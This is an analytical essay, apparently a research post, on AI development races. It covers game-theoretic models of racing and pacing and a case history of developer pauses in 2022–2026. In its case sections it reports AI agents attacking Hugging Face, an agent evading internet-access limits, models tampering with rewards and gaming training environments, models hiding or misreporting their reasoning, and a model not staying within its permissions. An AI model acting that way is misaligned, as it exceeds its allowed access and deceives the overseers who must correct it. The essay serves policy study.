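Models with a single decision can't show whether a threat of retaliation would work, because nobody gets a chance to retaliate.

### A race against a safety threshold

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change their development speed at any time, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (full speed). A firm's capability is the total of its past development. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1, as safety research and institutions improve. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold, but while it is above, both firms face a disaster with hazard rate *λ* that would permanently end their profits.

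Before any disaster, firm *i* earns profits at the rate

exp(*αAᵢ* − *βAⱼ*)

where *Aᵢ* is its own capability and *Aⱼ* is its rival's. Its own progress raises its profits at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate *β*. If both develop at full speed, each firm's profits grow at *α* − *β*. Firms discount future profits at rate *r*.

Two patterns of behaviour matter most, and both are based only on the current situation. In the racing pattern, both firms always develop at full speed. In the pacing pattern, firms that are level with each other race up to the threshold and then follow it at speed *g*. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, while the leader decides when to wait for it.

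Suppose the hazard rate is the same at every distance above the threshold. For each dollar a year of current profit, the two patterns are then worth

pacing = 1 / (*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*))

racing = 1 / (*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*)

to firms that start level on the threshold. Pacing is worth at least as much when *λ* is at least (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), which is the profit growth each firm gives up when both slow down. Below this cutoff, permanent pacing can't last, because either firm can guarantee itself the racing value by speeding up, whatever its rival does.

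A firm that slows down alone gives up more growth, because its rival keeps advancing at its expense. It accepts this loss only if the hazard rate is above a higher cutoff, (1 − *g*)*α*.

With *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *g* = 0.5 and *r* = 3, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

| Hazard rate | What survives | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing | Both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together |
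| From 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing | Both prefer to pace together, but neither wants to slow down alone |
| Above 1 | Pacing | A leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never does |

At a hazard rate of 0.9, each firm gets 0.400 if both pace and 0.345 if both race. Both patterns are stable, so the firms are in a trust dilemma. If a firm starts on the threshold with a lead of 0.1 and expects its rival to race forever, it gets 0.340 by pacing until the rival catches up and 0.345 by racing at once. It therefore races, even though both firms would do better if both paced.

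The pacing pattern holds even if neither firm remembers past cheating, because cheating changes the current situation. As soon as one firm gets slightly ahead, the other is behind and develops at full speed. The cheater starts a race and gains no lasting lead.

At a hazard rate of 0.3, racing is worth 0.435 to each firm and pacing is still worth 0.400, so the firms would race even if they trusted each other completely. The chance of disaster within one unit of time would be 26 percent, but each firm counts only its own lost profits. The firms would slow down only if their payoffs changed, for example through a legal penalty for racing.

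Faster safety progress also favours pacing, because firms give up less growth by following a faster-moving threshold. At a hazard rate of 0.9, pacing can be an equilibrium once *g* reaches 0.1, and racing stops being one once *g* passes 0.55. The second result depends on a constant hazard rate. If the rate starts at zero and rises slowly enough with distance from the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research moves at almost full speed.

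### What happens after a jump

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms improve smoothly, without capability jumps. The following extension, which is not theirs, adds a surprise breakthrough that leaves both firms level at a distance *D* above the threshold. The pacing pattern already covers level firms at any distance, so the model needs no other change.

They can pause until the threshold catches up, which takes *D*/*g*, and then pace. During the pause they still earn profits, but they also remain in danger because they already have the new systems. With a hazard rate of 0.9, waiting is worth

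0.256 + 0.144 × exp(−7.8*D*)

while racing is worth 0.345 from any starting point, because the hazard rate doesn't change with distance.

| Size of the jump | Value of waiting | Value of racing | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.370 | 0.345 | Pause |
| 0.062 | 0.345 | 0.345 | Indifferent |
| 0.10 | 0.322 | 0.345 | Race |
| 0.20 | 0.287 | 0.345 | Race |

The firms pause after a jump smaller than about 0.062 and race on after a larger one. A jump of exactly that size would require a pause of 0.124 units of time, with an 11 percent chance of disaster before it ended. After a larger jump, safety research would take so long to catch up that the firms prefer to take their profits while they can. Under this strategy, the firms therefore race when capability is furthest ahead of safety, even though neither has broken a promise or misjudged its rival.

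If only one firm jumps, the cutoff falls to about 0.043, because the leader would also have to give up its lead while the other firm caught up. After a jump larger than that, the leader would race forever.

These cutoffs are very sensitive to the assumptions. The next table changes one at a time for firms that are level after the jump.

| Assumption | Largest jump after which they pause |
|---|---|
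| As above | 0.062 |
| Firms discount the future half as steeply (*r* = 1.5) | 0.14 |
| Hazard rate of 2 | 0.14 |
| Faster safety progress (*g* = 0.8) | 0.17 |
| Pausing ends the danger at once | 0.29 |
| Hazard rises in proportion to distance | 0.65 |

The last row uses the slope from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, which makes racing from the threshold worth the same 0.345. The cutoff is ten times as large because waiting after a small overshoot is now fairly safe, while further racing keeps getting more dangerous. So the cutoff depends heavily on whether the danger comes mainly from having a powerful system or from building the next one. A firm that thinks the danger comes mainly from building has more reason to pause after a large jump.

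These numbers are not forecasts. If one unit of time were a year, a discount rate of 3 would mean that a dollar of profit next year was worth five cents today, and no real company discounts the future that heavily. In the extension, the jump is also a complete surprise to the firms. Firms that expected jumps might keep a safety margin, as described in the earlier section, by staying some distance below the threshold.

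### What memory adds

A firm with a history-dependent strategy can punish its rival for past conduct. Under the harshest version, a grim trigger, both firms pace as long as both have always paced, and race forever once either fails to pace.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this threat doesn't make pacing possible in more cases. As long as the hazard rate never exceeds (1 − *g*)*α*, a grim trigger and the state-based pattern both sustain permanent pacing exactly when pacing is worth at least as much as racing. The conditions match because racing is the worst punishment available, and under the state-based pattern a cheater already faces it when its rival speeds up to catch it.

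Memory can let firms take turns developing above the threshold. If *r* + *λ* is less than *α*, they may earn more this way than by pacing. Each firm will wait only if it expects the other to wait later, so both have to remember who went first. The example doesn't meet this condition, since *r* + *λ* is 3.9 and *α* is 2. Still, the result shows that closer cooperation between firms isn't necessarily safer, because taking turns involves risks that pacing avoids.

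Memory also matters more when a race is far from finished. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates developers that tend to imitate the strategies that earn the most. Some always develop safely, some never do, and some start safely and then copy what their rival did in the previous round. Unsafe developers move faster but risk a disaster that wipes out their gains.

In a short race, adding developers that copy their rivals doesn't change the outcome. The prize for finishing is far larger than anything a developer can earn along the way, and a developer that starts with a safe round is already behind when it retaliates. If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, everyone does better with safe development once the risk of disaster exceeds 33 percent, but imitation leads developers to behave safely only once it exceeds 78 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, they race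 even though they would all be better off developing safely.

In a long race, the gains from each round matter more than the final prize. Against unsafe rivals, copying then does better than unconditional safety if outsiders rarely catch those rivals, and worse if they catch them often. This suggests that a jump can weaken retaliation by bringing the finish closer, since a developer that expects to win soon has little reason to fear what its rival would do in later rounds.

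### When rivals see each other late

We have assumed so far that each firm always knows its rival's capability. In practice there is a deployment lag, during which a developer has a model that outsiders can't observe. A firm that cheats on a pacing agreement can use this time to build a lead.

Fudenberg and Koh analyse this with a rule that depends on history. A firm keeps pacing if it has always paced and everything it has seen of its rival is consistent with pacing. Otherwise it races. A firm that cheats gains (1 − *g*) units of capability for every unit of lag before its rival finds out, and keeps that lead during the race that follows. With the same numbers as before and a constant hazard rate of 0.9, the results of cheating are as follows.

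| Deployment lag | Lead when the rival finds out | Value of cheating | Value of pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.345 | 0.400 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.377 | 0.400 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.395 | 0.400 |
| 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.410 | 0.400 |

Pacing survives up to a lag of about 0.61. At a lower hazard rate of 0.6, it survives only up to a lag of about 0.09, because firms that face less danger have less to lose from a race. At a hazard rate of 1 or more, it survives at any lag. Embedded evaluators could shorten this lag by letting rivals see internal progress sooner.

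The model assumes that a system creates no danger until the firm deploys it. This is too optimistic, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. If hidden systems are dangerous too, a cheater runs more risk before it earns anything, which makes cheating less attractive. But its rival would also be exposed to a danger it couldn't see.

A grim trigger works badly if capabilities can jump. In the model, progress depends only on the speed a firm chooses, so a firm that is further ahead than pacing allows must have cheated. But a real developer might pace faithfully and still have a lucky breakthrough. Its rival would see the same lead that cheating would produce and, under the grim trigger, would start a permanent race.

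The state-based pacing pattern is more forgiving than a grim trigger. Suppose two firms are level until one has a lucky jump of 0.03, which both see immediately. The lucky firm pauses until the other catches up, and then both wait for safety. For each dollar a year of current profit, this is worth 0.360 to the lucky firm and 0.392 to the other, compared with 0.345 each under a grim trigger.

But if firms excuse every lead as luck, a cheater can claim to have been lucky. Embedded evaluators could help here too by checking how much computing power and staff time the firm put into research, since a lucky firm gets more capability from the same effort. Punishing firms for what they did would therefore be safer than punishing them for how capable their models are. A lucky firm would still have to wait for the others, but nobody would need to abandon the agreement.

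### When more transparency can hurt

The deployment-lag model assumes that each firm knows its rival is rational. A companion model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops this assumption. In this model, each firm develops at full speed until it stops for good. The danger comes only from development, so it ends when both firms have stopped.

The two firms eventually stop racing if each can see immediately when the other stops and the danger comes to outweigh what a firm could gain by carrying on alone. At that point, a firm that stops knows its rival will see this and stop too. The firms may still go further than is best for them jointly, because each ignores the profits its progress takes from the other.

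Delay in noticing that a rival has stopped makes this harder, because the firm that stops first loses ground in the meantime. In the paper's example, the profit rates are *α* = 0.5 and *β* = 0.25, the hazard rate is 1 and the discount rate is 0.1. For each dollar a year of current profit, stopping together is worth $10 and racing forever is worth about $1.20. But if firms take more than 15 units of time on average to notice that a rival has stopped, they may both race until there is a disaster. If they notice much sooner, they eventually stop, though each would prefer to stop second. Under some further conditions, as the detection lag gets shorter, the distance they overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion.

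The paper then adds the possibility that a rival will never stop. It defines trust as the probability that the rival is rational. With an average detection lag of 2, the formulas give three ranges.

| Trust in the rival | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Firms race until disaster |
| About 9% to 17% | They may stop at once or race until disaster |
| Above about 17% | Two rational firms will probably stop, and this becomes more likely as trust rises |

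These percentages are low because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing, so even a small chance of that outcome justifies some risk. Firms would need more trust if the technology were less dangerous.

Faster detection doesn't always help. At a trust level of about 8 percent, firms can agree to stop together if the average detection lag is longer than 2.3, because waiting for proof would take too long. If the lag is between 0.56 and 2.3, each firm prefers to keep developing until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Below 0.56, a firm benefits from stopping first because a rational rival will notice quickly enough.

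When rivals barely trust each other, partial transparency, such as a programme of slow inspections, could replace an agreement based on a shared date with one in which everybody waits for everybody else. At higher levels of trust, either firm can stop first and expect the other to follow, and faster detection makes that easier. In the model, though, even instant detection doesn't remove the need for trust, since a firm will stop first only if it thinks there is at least about a 5 percent chance that its rival is rational.

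### How much faster rivals might go

None of these models estimates how much competition speeds up real AI development. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, attempts to do so using a scenario by the AI Futures Project. It covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

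The three companies in Gan's model each choose a fixed share of computing power for capability research and keep it throughout, so they can't respond to a jump or punish a rival. Gan compares the shares they would choose individually with those they would choose as a group.

| Rule | Research share | Months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each company chooses its own speed | 50% | 18 | 75% |
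| The same, with no prize for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| A common rule that adds at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| A common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Two incentives make the companies go faster than they would under a common rule. Each company counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, and each hopes to take the commercial prize from the others. Gan finds that removing the prize first would close about 91 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk, but removing it when the companies already counted all the danger from their own work would close only 39 percent. The two incentives multiply each other, so no single figure gives the effect of competition for the prize.

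Gan assumed the 50 percent research share rather than deriving it from observed behaviour, then chose how strongly the prize rewards speed so that the model would produce that share. If the period takes less than about 13 months at full speed, no strength of reward can produce it. The comparison between 18 and 69 months therefore illustrates what competition could do under pessimistic assumptions about danger.

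The model is more useful for checking whether one company's restraint would spread. If one company adopts the common rule's slow speed, the others slow down only part of the way. If they all promised to adopt it, each could still gain by speeding up again. Publishing all capability research immediately would remove the incentive to go faster in both cases, because no company could get ahead and each company's work would affect the danger from all of them. But real companies publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals could also read the results.

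### What two-firm models leave out

Gan's results suggest that having more companies makes development faster and more dangerous. When he holds the industry's danger constant for any speed the companies share, two companies take about 28 months and face a 53 percent chance of catastrophe, while four take less than 15 months and face an 81 percent chance. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, covers only two firms. With more firms, a careful pair could lose its reason to pace itself if a third raced past both.

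The modelled firms also agree on the hazard rate, which nobody knows for real AI systems. Suppose one firm in the earlier example believes it is 0.9 and the other believes it is 0.3. The second firm prefers to race whatever the first does. The first would like to pace with a rival that shared its estimate, but 0.9 is below the cutoff for slowing down alone, so it races too. If it believed the hazard rate was 1.2, it would slow down for a while even if its rival kept racing. Better evidence about danger could therefore change behaviour without a new agreement, but only if both firms found it convincing.

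In the model, safety progress is fixed externally, so the firms can't raise *g* by doing more safety research. In reality, a pause might free computing power for that research and shorten the wait after a jump. But safety research can also encourage racing. In Gan's model, a 25 percent improvement in how much companies learn from safety research would cut the risk from 75 to 63 percent if they kept the same speed, but they speed up, so the risk falls only to 66 percent. Fudenberg and Koh instead find that faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. The results probably differ because their firms can avoid all danger by staying at the threshold, whereas Gan's companies always face some and can trade part of any improvement for speed.

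The two-firm race also leaves out the choice of when to release a finished model. That choice matters most for regulators and comes up again in the discussion of them.

### What the situation has to include

People who want to respond to each system as it arrives would look at its abilities and the state of the market. A strategy based only on the current situation needs a description that also covers several other things if it is to work reliably between rivals.

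- Rivals' internal capabilities. A developer that sees only released models is responding to where its rivals stood months ago.
- The distance between capability and safety, and what would happen to the danger during a pause. These largely determine whether it makes sense to stop after a jump.
- Current research effort. Without this, a developer can't distinguish a lucky rival from one that is secretly racing.
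- The rival's reliability. A broken promise changes the chance that it will keep the next one, and a developer can record this as a probability without remembering every incident.
- The status of any agreement. If developers have agreed to punish a violation for six months, they need to know whether a punishment is under way and when it ends.

The last two items depend on past events, as the right to castle does in chess. Once a developer includes them in its description of the situation, a history-dependent strategy becomes a state-based one. The practical disagreement is then about what developers should have to record and disclose. OpenAI's clause, for example, could support restraint if it also required OpenAI to track whether a careless rival had restored its safeguards, and to restore its own when that happened.

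Developers in a trust dilemma can't decide whether to hold back from a description of the current situation alone, even a complete one. They also need a reason to expect restraint from each other, such as a public agreement. After a jump large enough to make racing more profitable than waiting, expecting restraint isn't enough either. A developer can then be sure of stopping only if it bound itself before the jump or if someone else is able to stop it.

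## What developers did when capabilities rose sharply

Since 2022, developers have often sped up when a rival gained on them. But in 2026 they also paused training, froze changes to their own research systems and withheld a finished model while rivals carried on. Competition therefore doesn't make restraint impossible, though it may limit how long a developer can hold back.

### Speeding up after a rival's release

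When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google already had a comparable language model, LaMDA, but was keeping it from the public. CNBC reported that in December Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, told staff that Google had more reputation to lose than a start-up and had to move more cautiously. Later that month, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". In January, the Times reported that Google planned to speed up its reviews of whether new products are fair and safe.

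Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, a day before Microsoft announced its own. Bard's first advertisement contained a factual error, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google opened Bard to the public in March anyway. Bloomberg later reported that a manager had overruled staff who thought it wasn't ready.

Google held back its own chatbot until a major rival released ChatGPT. This is good evidence for the claim about competition, but weaker evidence about capability jumps, because ChatGPT was only modestly better than earlier models and the surprise was how many people wanted to use it.

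The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a reasoning model close to OpenAI's best, on 20 January 2025. A week later Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, but it had announced that approximate date in December, so it is hard to tell whether R1 affected the timing. Dario Amodei responded to R1 by arguing for stricter controls on chip exports.

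In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models for dangers, compared with about six months for GPT-4. Eight unnamed people described the change and blamed competition. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. That may be true, but one person who had tested GPT-4 said some of its dangerous abilities were found only after two months.

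Google's Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's models on many tests in November 2025. At the start of December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff, according to the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI delayed advertising and several other products to concentrate on ChatGPT, and released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. An OpenAI executive said the model had been in development for months. The projects OpenAI is known to have delayed were commercial, so competition changed the company's priorities but did not necessarily lower its safety standards.

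### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and shut it off three days later. According to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026), the US Commerce Department had issued a directive signed by its secretary, Howard Lutnick. It barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without an export licence. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

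The US government issued its directive to suspend access to Fable 5 because Amazon researchers had reported a way around some of the model's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the directive gave no specifics about the national security concern. Anthropic later tested several weaker models and found that they could do the same things without a bypass. In its statement, quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*, Anthropic warned that applying the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

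The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the export controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* says the shutdown lasted 18 days and that a single new safety filter ended the dispute. Anthropic concedes that the filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) calls the shutdown commercially costly but gives no figure, and reports critics' complaint that Chinese developers gained valuable time.

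Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the US government also asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI complied, but said such oversight shouldn't become permanent.

The government imposed the suspension, so it isn't evidence that a developer will restrain itself. The suspension also came during a political quarrel in which the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, after a dispute over military uses of Claude. The quarrel makes it harder to know how the government would have treated another company's model, though its request to OpenAI suggests it wasn't simply punishing Anthropic.

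### OpenAI's pauses

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then decided case by case which other work could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release.

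In a separate case, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August, from evaluations and expert assessments, that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in Astra. The next day, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company was pausing all internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of such abilities.

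OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer, until 28 August. Even if that hold began on the day of the attack, it lasted less than seven weeks. Meanwhile, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), smaller training runs, evaluations and work on customer products continued. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work when moving to its new secure systems, so the slowdown should have delayed capability researchers more than safety researchers.

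OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but published no total. Fortune's experts estimated that the computing used to investigate the attack cost $4 million to $15 million, which is modest for a company of OpenAI's size. Lost research time probably cost more. Astra reached its first customers in early September, less than a month after the halt. OpenAI hadn't announced a release date beforehand, so outsiders can't calculate how late Astra was.

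In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Helen Toner called the August pause a positive sign and argued that the aim should be "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety standard, not a fixed delay. OpenAI's next pause came closer to that aim. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access. OpenAI stopped the run, and within days said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents involving government websites. OpenAI gave no date for resuming training, saying it would do so only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

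### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic began holding back work months before the summer's incidents, but did not give a full account until 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In February, during reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview, staff saw signs that the model was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. They discarded three days of training, changed the tasks responsible and resumed from an earlier copy of the model.

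By spring, Anthropic was producing new training environments (simulated tasks in which a model practises and earns rewards) faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to the environments in use for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than a tenth of them for problems such as broken tasks or rewards a model could get by cheating, and returned them to use only after fixing them.

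In April, the month it restricted Mythos Preview to defenders, Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Product teams stopped most work on new features. Each reassigned team had to meet set conditions before it could return to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic said it expected its defences to fall further behind because its use of AI agents was growing and Mythos was capable enough for well-resourced attackers to want to steal it.

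After the summer's disclosures that Claude models had acted on real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models. It also paused its own cyber tests briefly and the riskier training environments for several weeks. By the end of August, most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still awaiting review.

An experiment partly supports this narrow kind of pause. Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments where models could cheat. In simulations, the resulting model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own rewards to get a better score. Anthropic's ordinary models misbehaved less in the same simulations. Removing such environments therefore seems worthwhile, although Anthropic doesn't think cheating in training was the only cause of the incidents.

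Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) points out that neither company had stopped developing AI altogether. In Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026), former OpenAI employee Steven Adler calls the pauses a good first step but asks for slowdowns that outsiders can predict and verify, instead of ad hoc decisions.

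### A withheld model and its replacement

On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions. OpenAI confirmed in November that it had held the model back.

OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon overtook GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's overall index and cost less to use. By mid-November, Fable 5.2 had 65 points on that index, Gemini 4 Carbon 60, and GPT-6 Astra about 57. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 62, on 17 November, seven weeks after the news of the shelving.

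This is probably the best evidence against the strict claim, because OpenAI left a finished model unreleased while two rivals passed it. But the sacrifice was limited, because OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra and had already released GPT-6.1 Sol, a smaller model from the 6.1 generation. GPT-6.1 Astra also might not have sold for long, because a strong successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was on the way. By OpenAI's own figures, that model beat GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost per task.

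The replacement also brought new risks. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that the replacement is OpenAI's first public model to reach High for AI self-improvement, meaning that it can speed up the development of new AI. Like its smaller sibling, it is also rated Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters in response. Better scores don't show whether the new model respects limits that GPT-6.1 Astra ignored, which would need to be checked before calling the delay a success.

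### The report on unreleased models

On 24 November, Axios published Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. More than two dozen people supplied its main claims, and Mills names none of them. They told her that

- both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believe anyone can release these models safely,
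- the models have been difficult, and sometimes impossible, to control in internal tests, and some have hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it,
- people inside and outside the companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models in-house or stop training new ones, and
- some employees fear that executives will choose profit over safety.

An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that a model can be dangerous even if it never leaves the company, and that Anthropic was prepared to delay its own work at its own expense.

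Part of the unnamed sources' account matches what the companies have already said publicly. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, so Anthropic clearly has stronger models than it sells. Pachocki had already written that OpenAI was finding its models' reasoning harder to monitor. But two dozen sources are too few to establish what "many" employees believe at companies that employ thousands.

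In its reply, Anthropic also identifies a weakness in withholding models. A model can do harm before its release, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Withholding a model protects the public from misuse but doesn't necessarily slow the race, because a developer can keep using its best model for research in-house, and rivals then know less about how far ahead it is.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

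Six days after the Axios report, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining from November to January. Public reaction to the report can't have caused the delay, because an Anthropic spokesperson had already mentioned it to Axios. In the explanation that StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei says that no safety or security incident prompted the delay, and that the company had raised its standards for the next generation of models.

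Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff away from the teams that advance its models, and that its current models remain available. UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* adds that Anthropic may extend the delay if the safety work isn't good enough by January, and that smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic also postponed some launches, and delayed using one advanced model throughout the company until it had done more tests. The delay in internal use addresses the danger from models that stay in-house.

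A six-week delay could set a developer back roughly 1.6 points on Epoch's index, based on the recent pace of 14 points a year. Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?* relays METR's estimate that Anthropic may be improving about twice as fast as it used to, which would raise its loss to roughly three points. The actual loss is probably smaller, because Anthropic can keep improving its existing models during the delay. Anthropic also had more room to wait than a developer that was behind, because its Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis's index when it announced the delay.

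Gangwar (2026) asked the next day, in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, whether anyone else would do the same. Altman and Brockman had already responded by proposing limits on the whole industry.

### Comparing the cases

"Test" in the table includes problems that staff noticed while monitoring a training run.

| Date | Action | Trigger | Length | Known cost | Rivals |
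|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2022 | Google hurries to release Bard | ChatGPT | Under four months | About $100 billion in market value after an error | Microsoft announced its own chatbot |
| Jan 2025 | OpenAI promises earlier releases | DeepSeek R1 | Days | Unknown | Amodei argued for export controls |
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI reportedly shortens safety tests | Competition in general | Days of testing instead of months | Unknown | Unknown |
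| Dec 2025 | OpenAI declares "code red" | Gemini 3 | New model within two weeks | Other products delayed | Google continued |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic discards part of a training run | Test | Three days | Three days of training | Did not know |
| Apr 2026 | Anthropic freezes changes to training environments | Test | About a month | Unknown | Probably did not know |
| Apr 2026 | Anthropic moves 150 engineers to security | Forecast | Until early summer for most teams | Most new features paused | Continued |
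| June 2026 | Anthropic suspends Fable 5 | Government order | 18 days | Lost business, no figure | OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request |
| July to Aug 2026 | OpenAI pauses training and holds its largest run | Incident | Two weeks, and under seven weeks for the largest run | "Great cost", no total | Anthropic paused some work after its own incidents |
| Aug 2026 | OpenAI halts some Astra work | Test | Until the work met new security rules | Part of the same cost | Continued |
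| Aug 2026 | Anthropic pauses riskier training environments | Incident | Several weeks, longer for some | Unknown | OpenAI had paused after its own incident |
| Sept 2026 | OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models | Incident | No date set for restarting | Unknown | Continued |
| Sept 2026 | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Test | Seven weeks until its successor | Two rivals overtook its best public model | Released stronger models |
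| Nov 2026 | Anthropic delays pretraining | Forecast | At least six weeks | More than 100 staff moved | OpenAI's leaders proposed industry limits |

Developers chose to hold back nine times, not counting Fable 5. Four decisions followed a test result, three followed an incident, and two followed a forecast. OpenAI's summer pause could fit two of these categories, since the company also cited its early evidence about Astra. The two forecasts were also partly based on existing evidence. Anthropic already had Mythos Preview when it moved its engineers in April, and it delayed pretraining in November soon after METR measured its acceleration.

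Developers thus mostly responded to dangers they had already seen. After the August pauses, an AI commentator known as Roon, widely believed to work at OpenAI, asked companies to slow down before the next loss of control instead of after it, in a comment Nolan quotes. The November delay is the clearest case of a company slowing down in advance.

At least some rivals carried on during all nine pauses, and no developer is known to have made its decision to pause conditional on a rival pausing too. OpenAI and Anthropic both held work back in the summer, each after its own incidents and not under an agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm slows down alone only if it thinks the danger outweighs the ground it loses. Either developers now think the danger is that high, or their pauses have set them back too little to be a real test.

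The length of the pauses favours the second explanation. No developer in the nine cases is known to have delayed a major training run or its next flagship model by much more than seven weeks. The leading American companies can be a few months apart, so a developer could pause this long without permanently losing its place. OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 for longer in 2019, but it wasn't yet selling access to its models. However, the pauses may also have been short because the repairs took only weeks. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require a case in which a safeguard took six months to build, and none of the nine is known to be one.

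### Other reasons to hold back

Both companies were reportedly preparing to go public when they paused work in the summer. Anthropic had filed a draft prospectus in June and was reportedly hoping to raise as much as $75 billion. Another serious incident could have spoiled an offering of that size, so even a company that cared only about money might have paused for a few weeks.

Anthropic had already listed its shares when it announced the November delay. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the shares fell below their offer price for the first time, in premarket trading, on the day of the Axios report. Anthropic announced the delay six days later, which a company worried only about its share price might not have done, though investors may also prefer a short delay to a disaster.

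Politicians and employees were also pressing the companies. More than 1,100 employees had signed the open letter on pacing, and Nolan reports that some people in the industry thought it had led directly to the August pauses. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) describes lawmakers stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill that month. Anthropic took its steps in February and April, before anyone had signed the letter, so the letter can't explain them, though it may help explain why the company described them publicly in August.

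Competition may sometimes encourage restraint. Amodei writes that when recruits join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. Nolan saw OpenAI and Anthropic competing in September to look more attentive to safety, while trying not to slow down so much that they lost customers. If that is right, rivalry encourages short, visible pauses rather than long ones.

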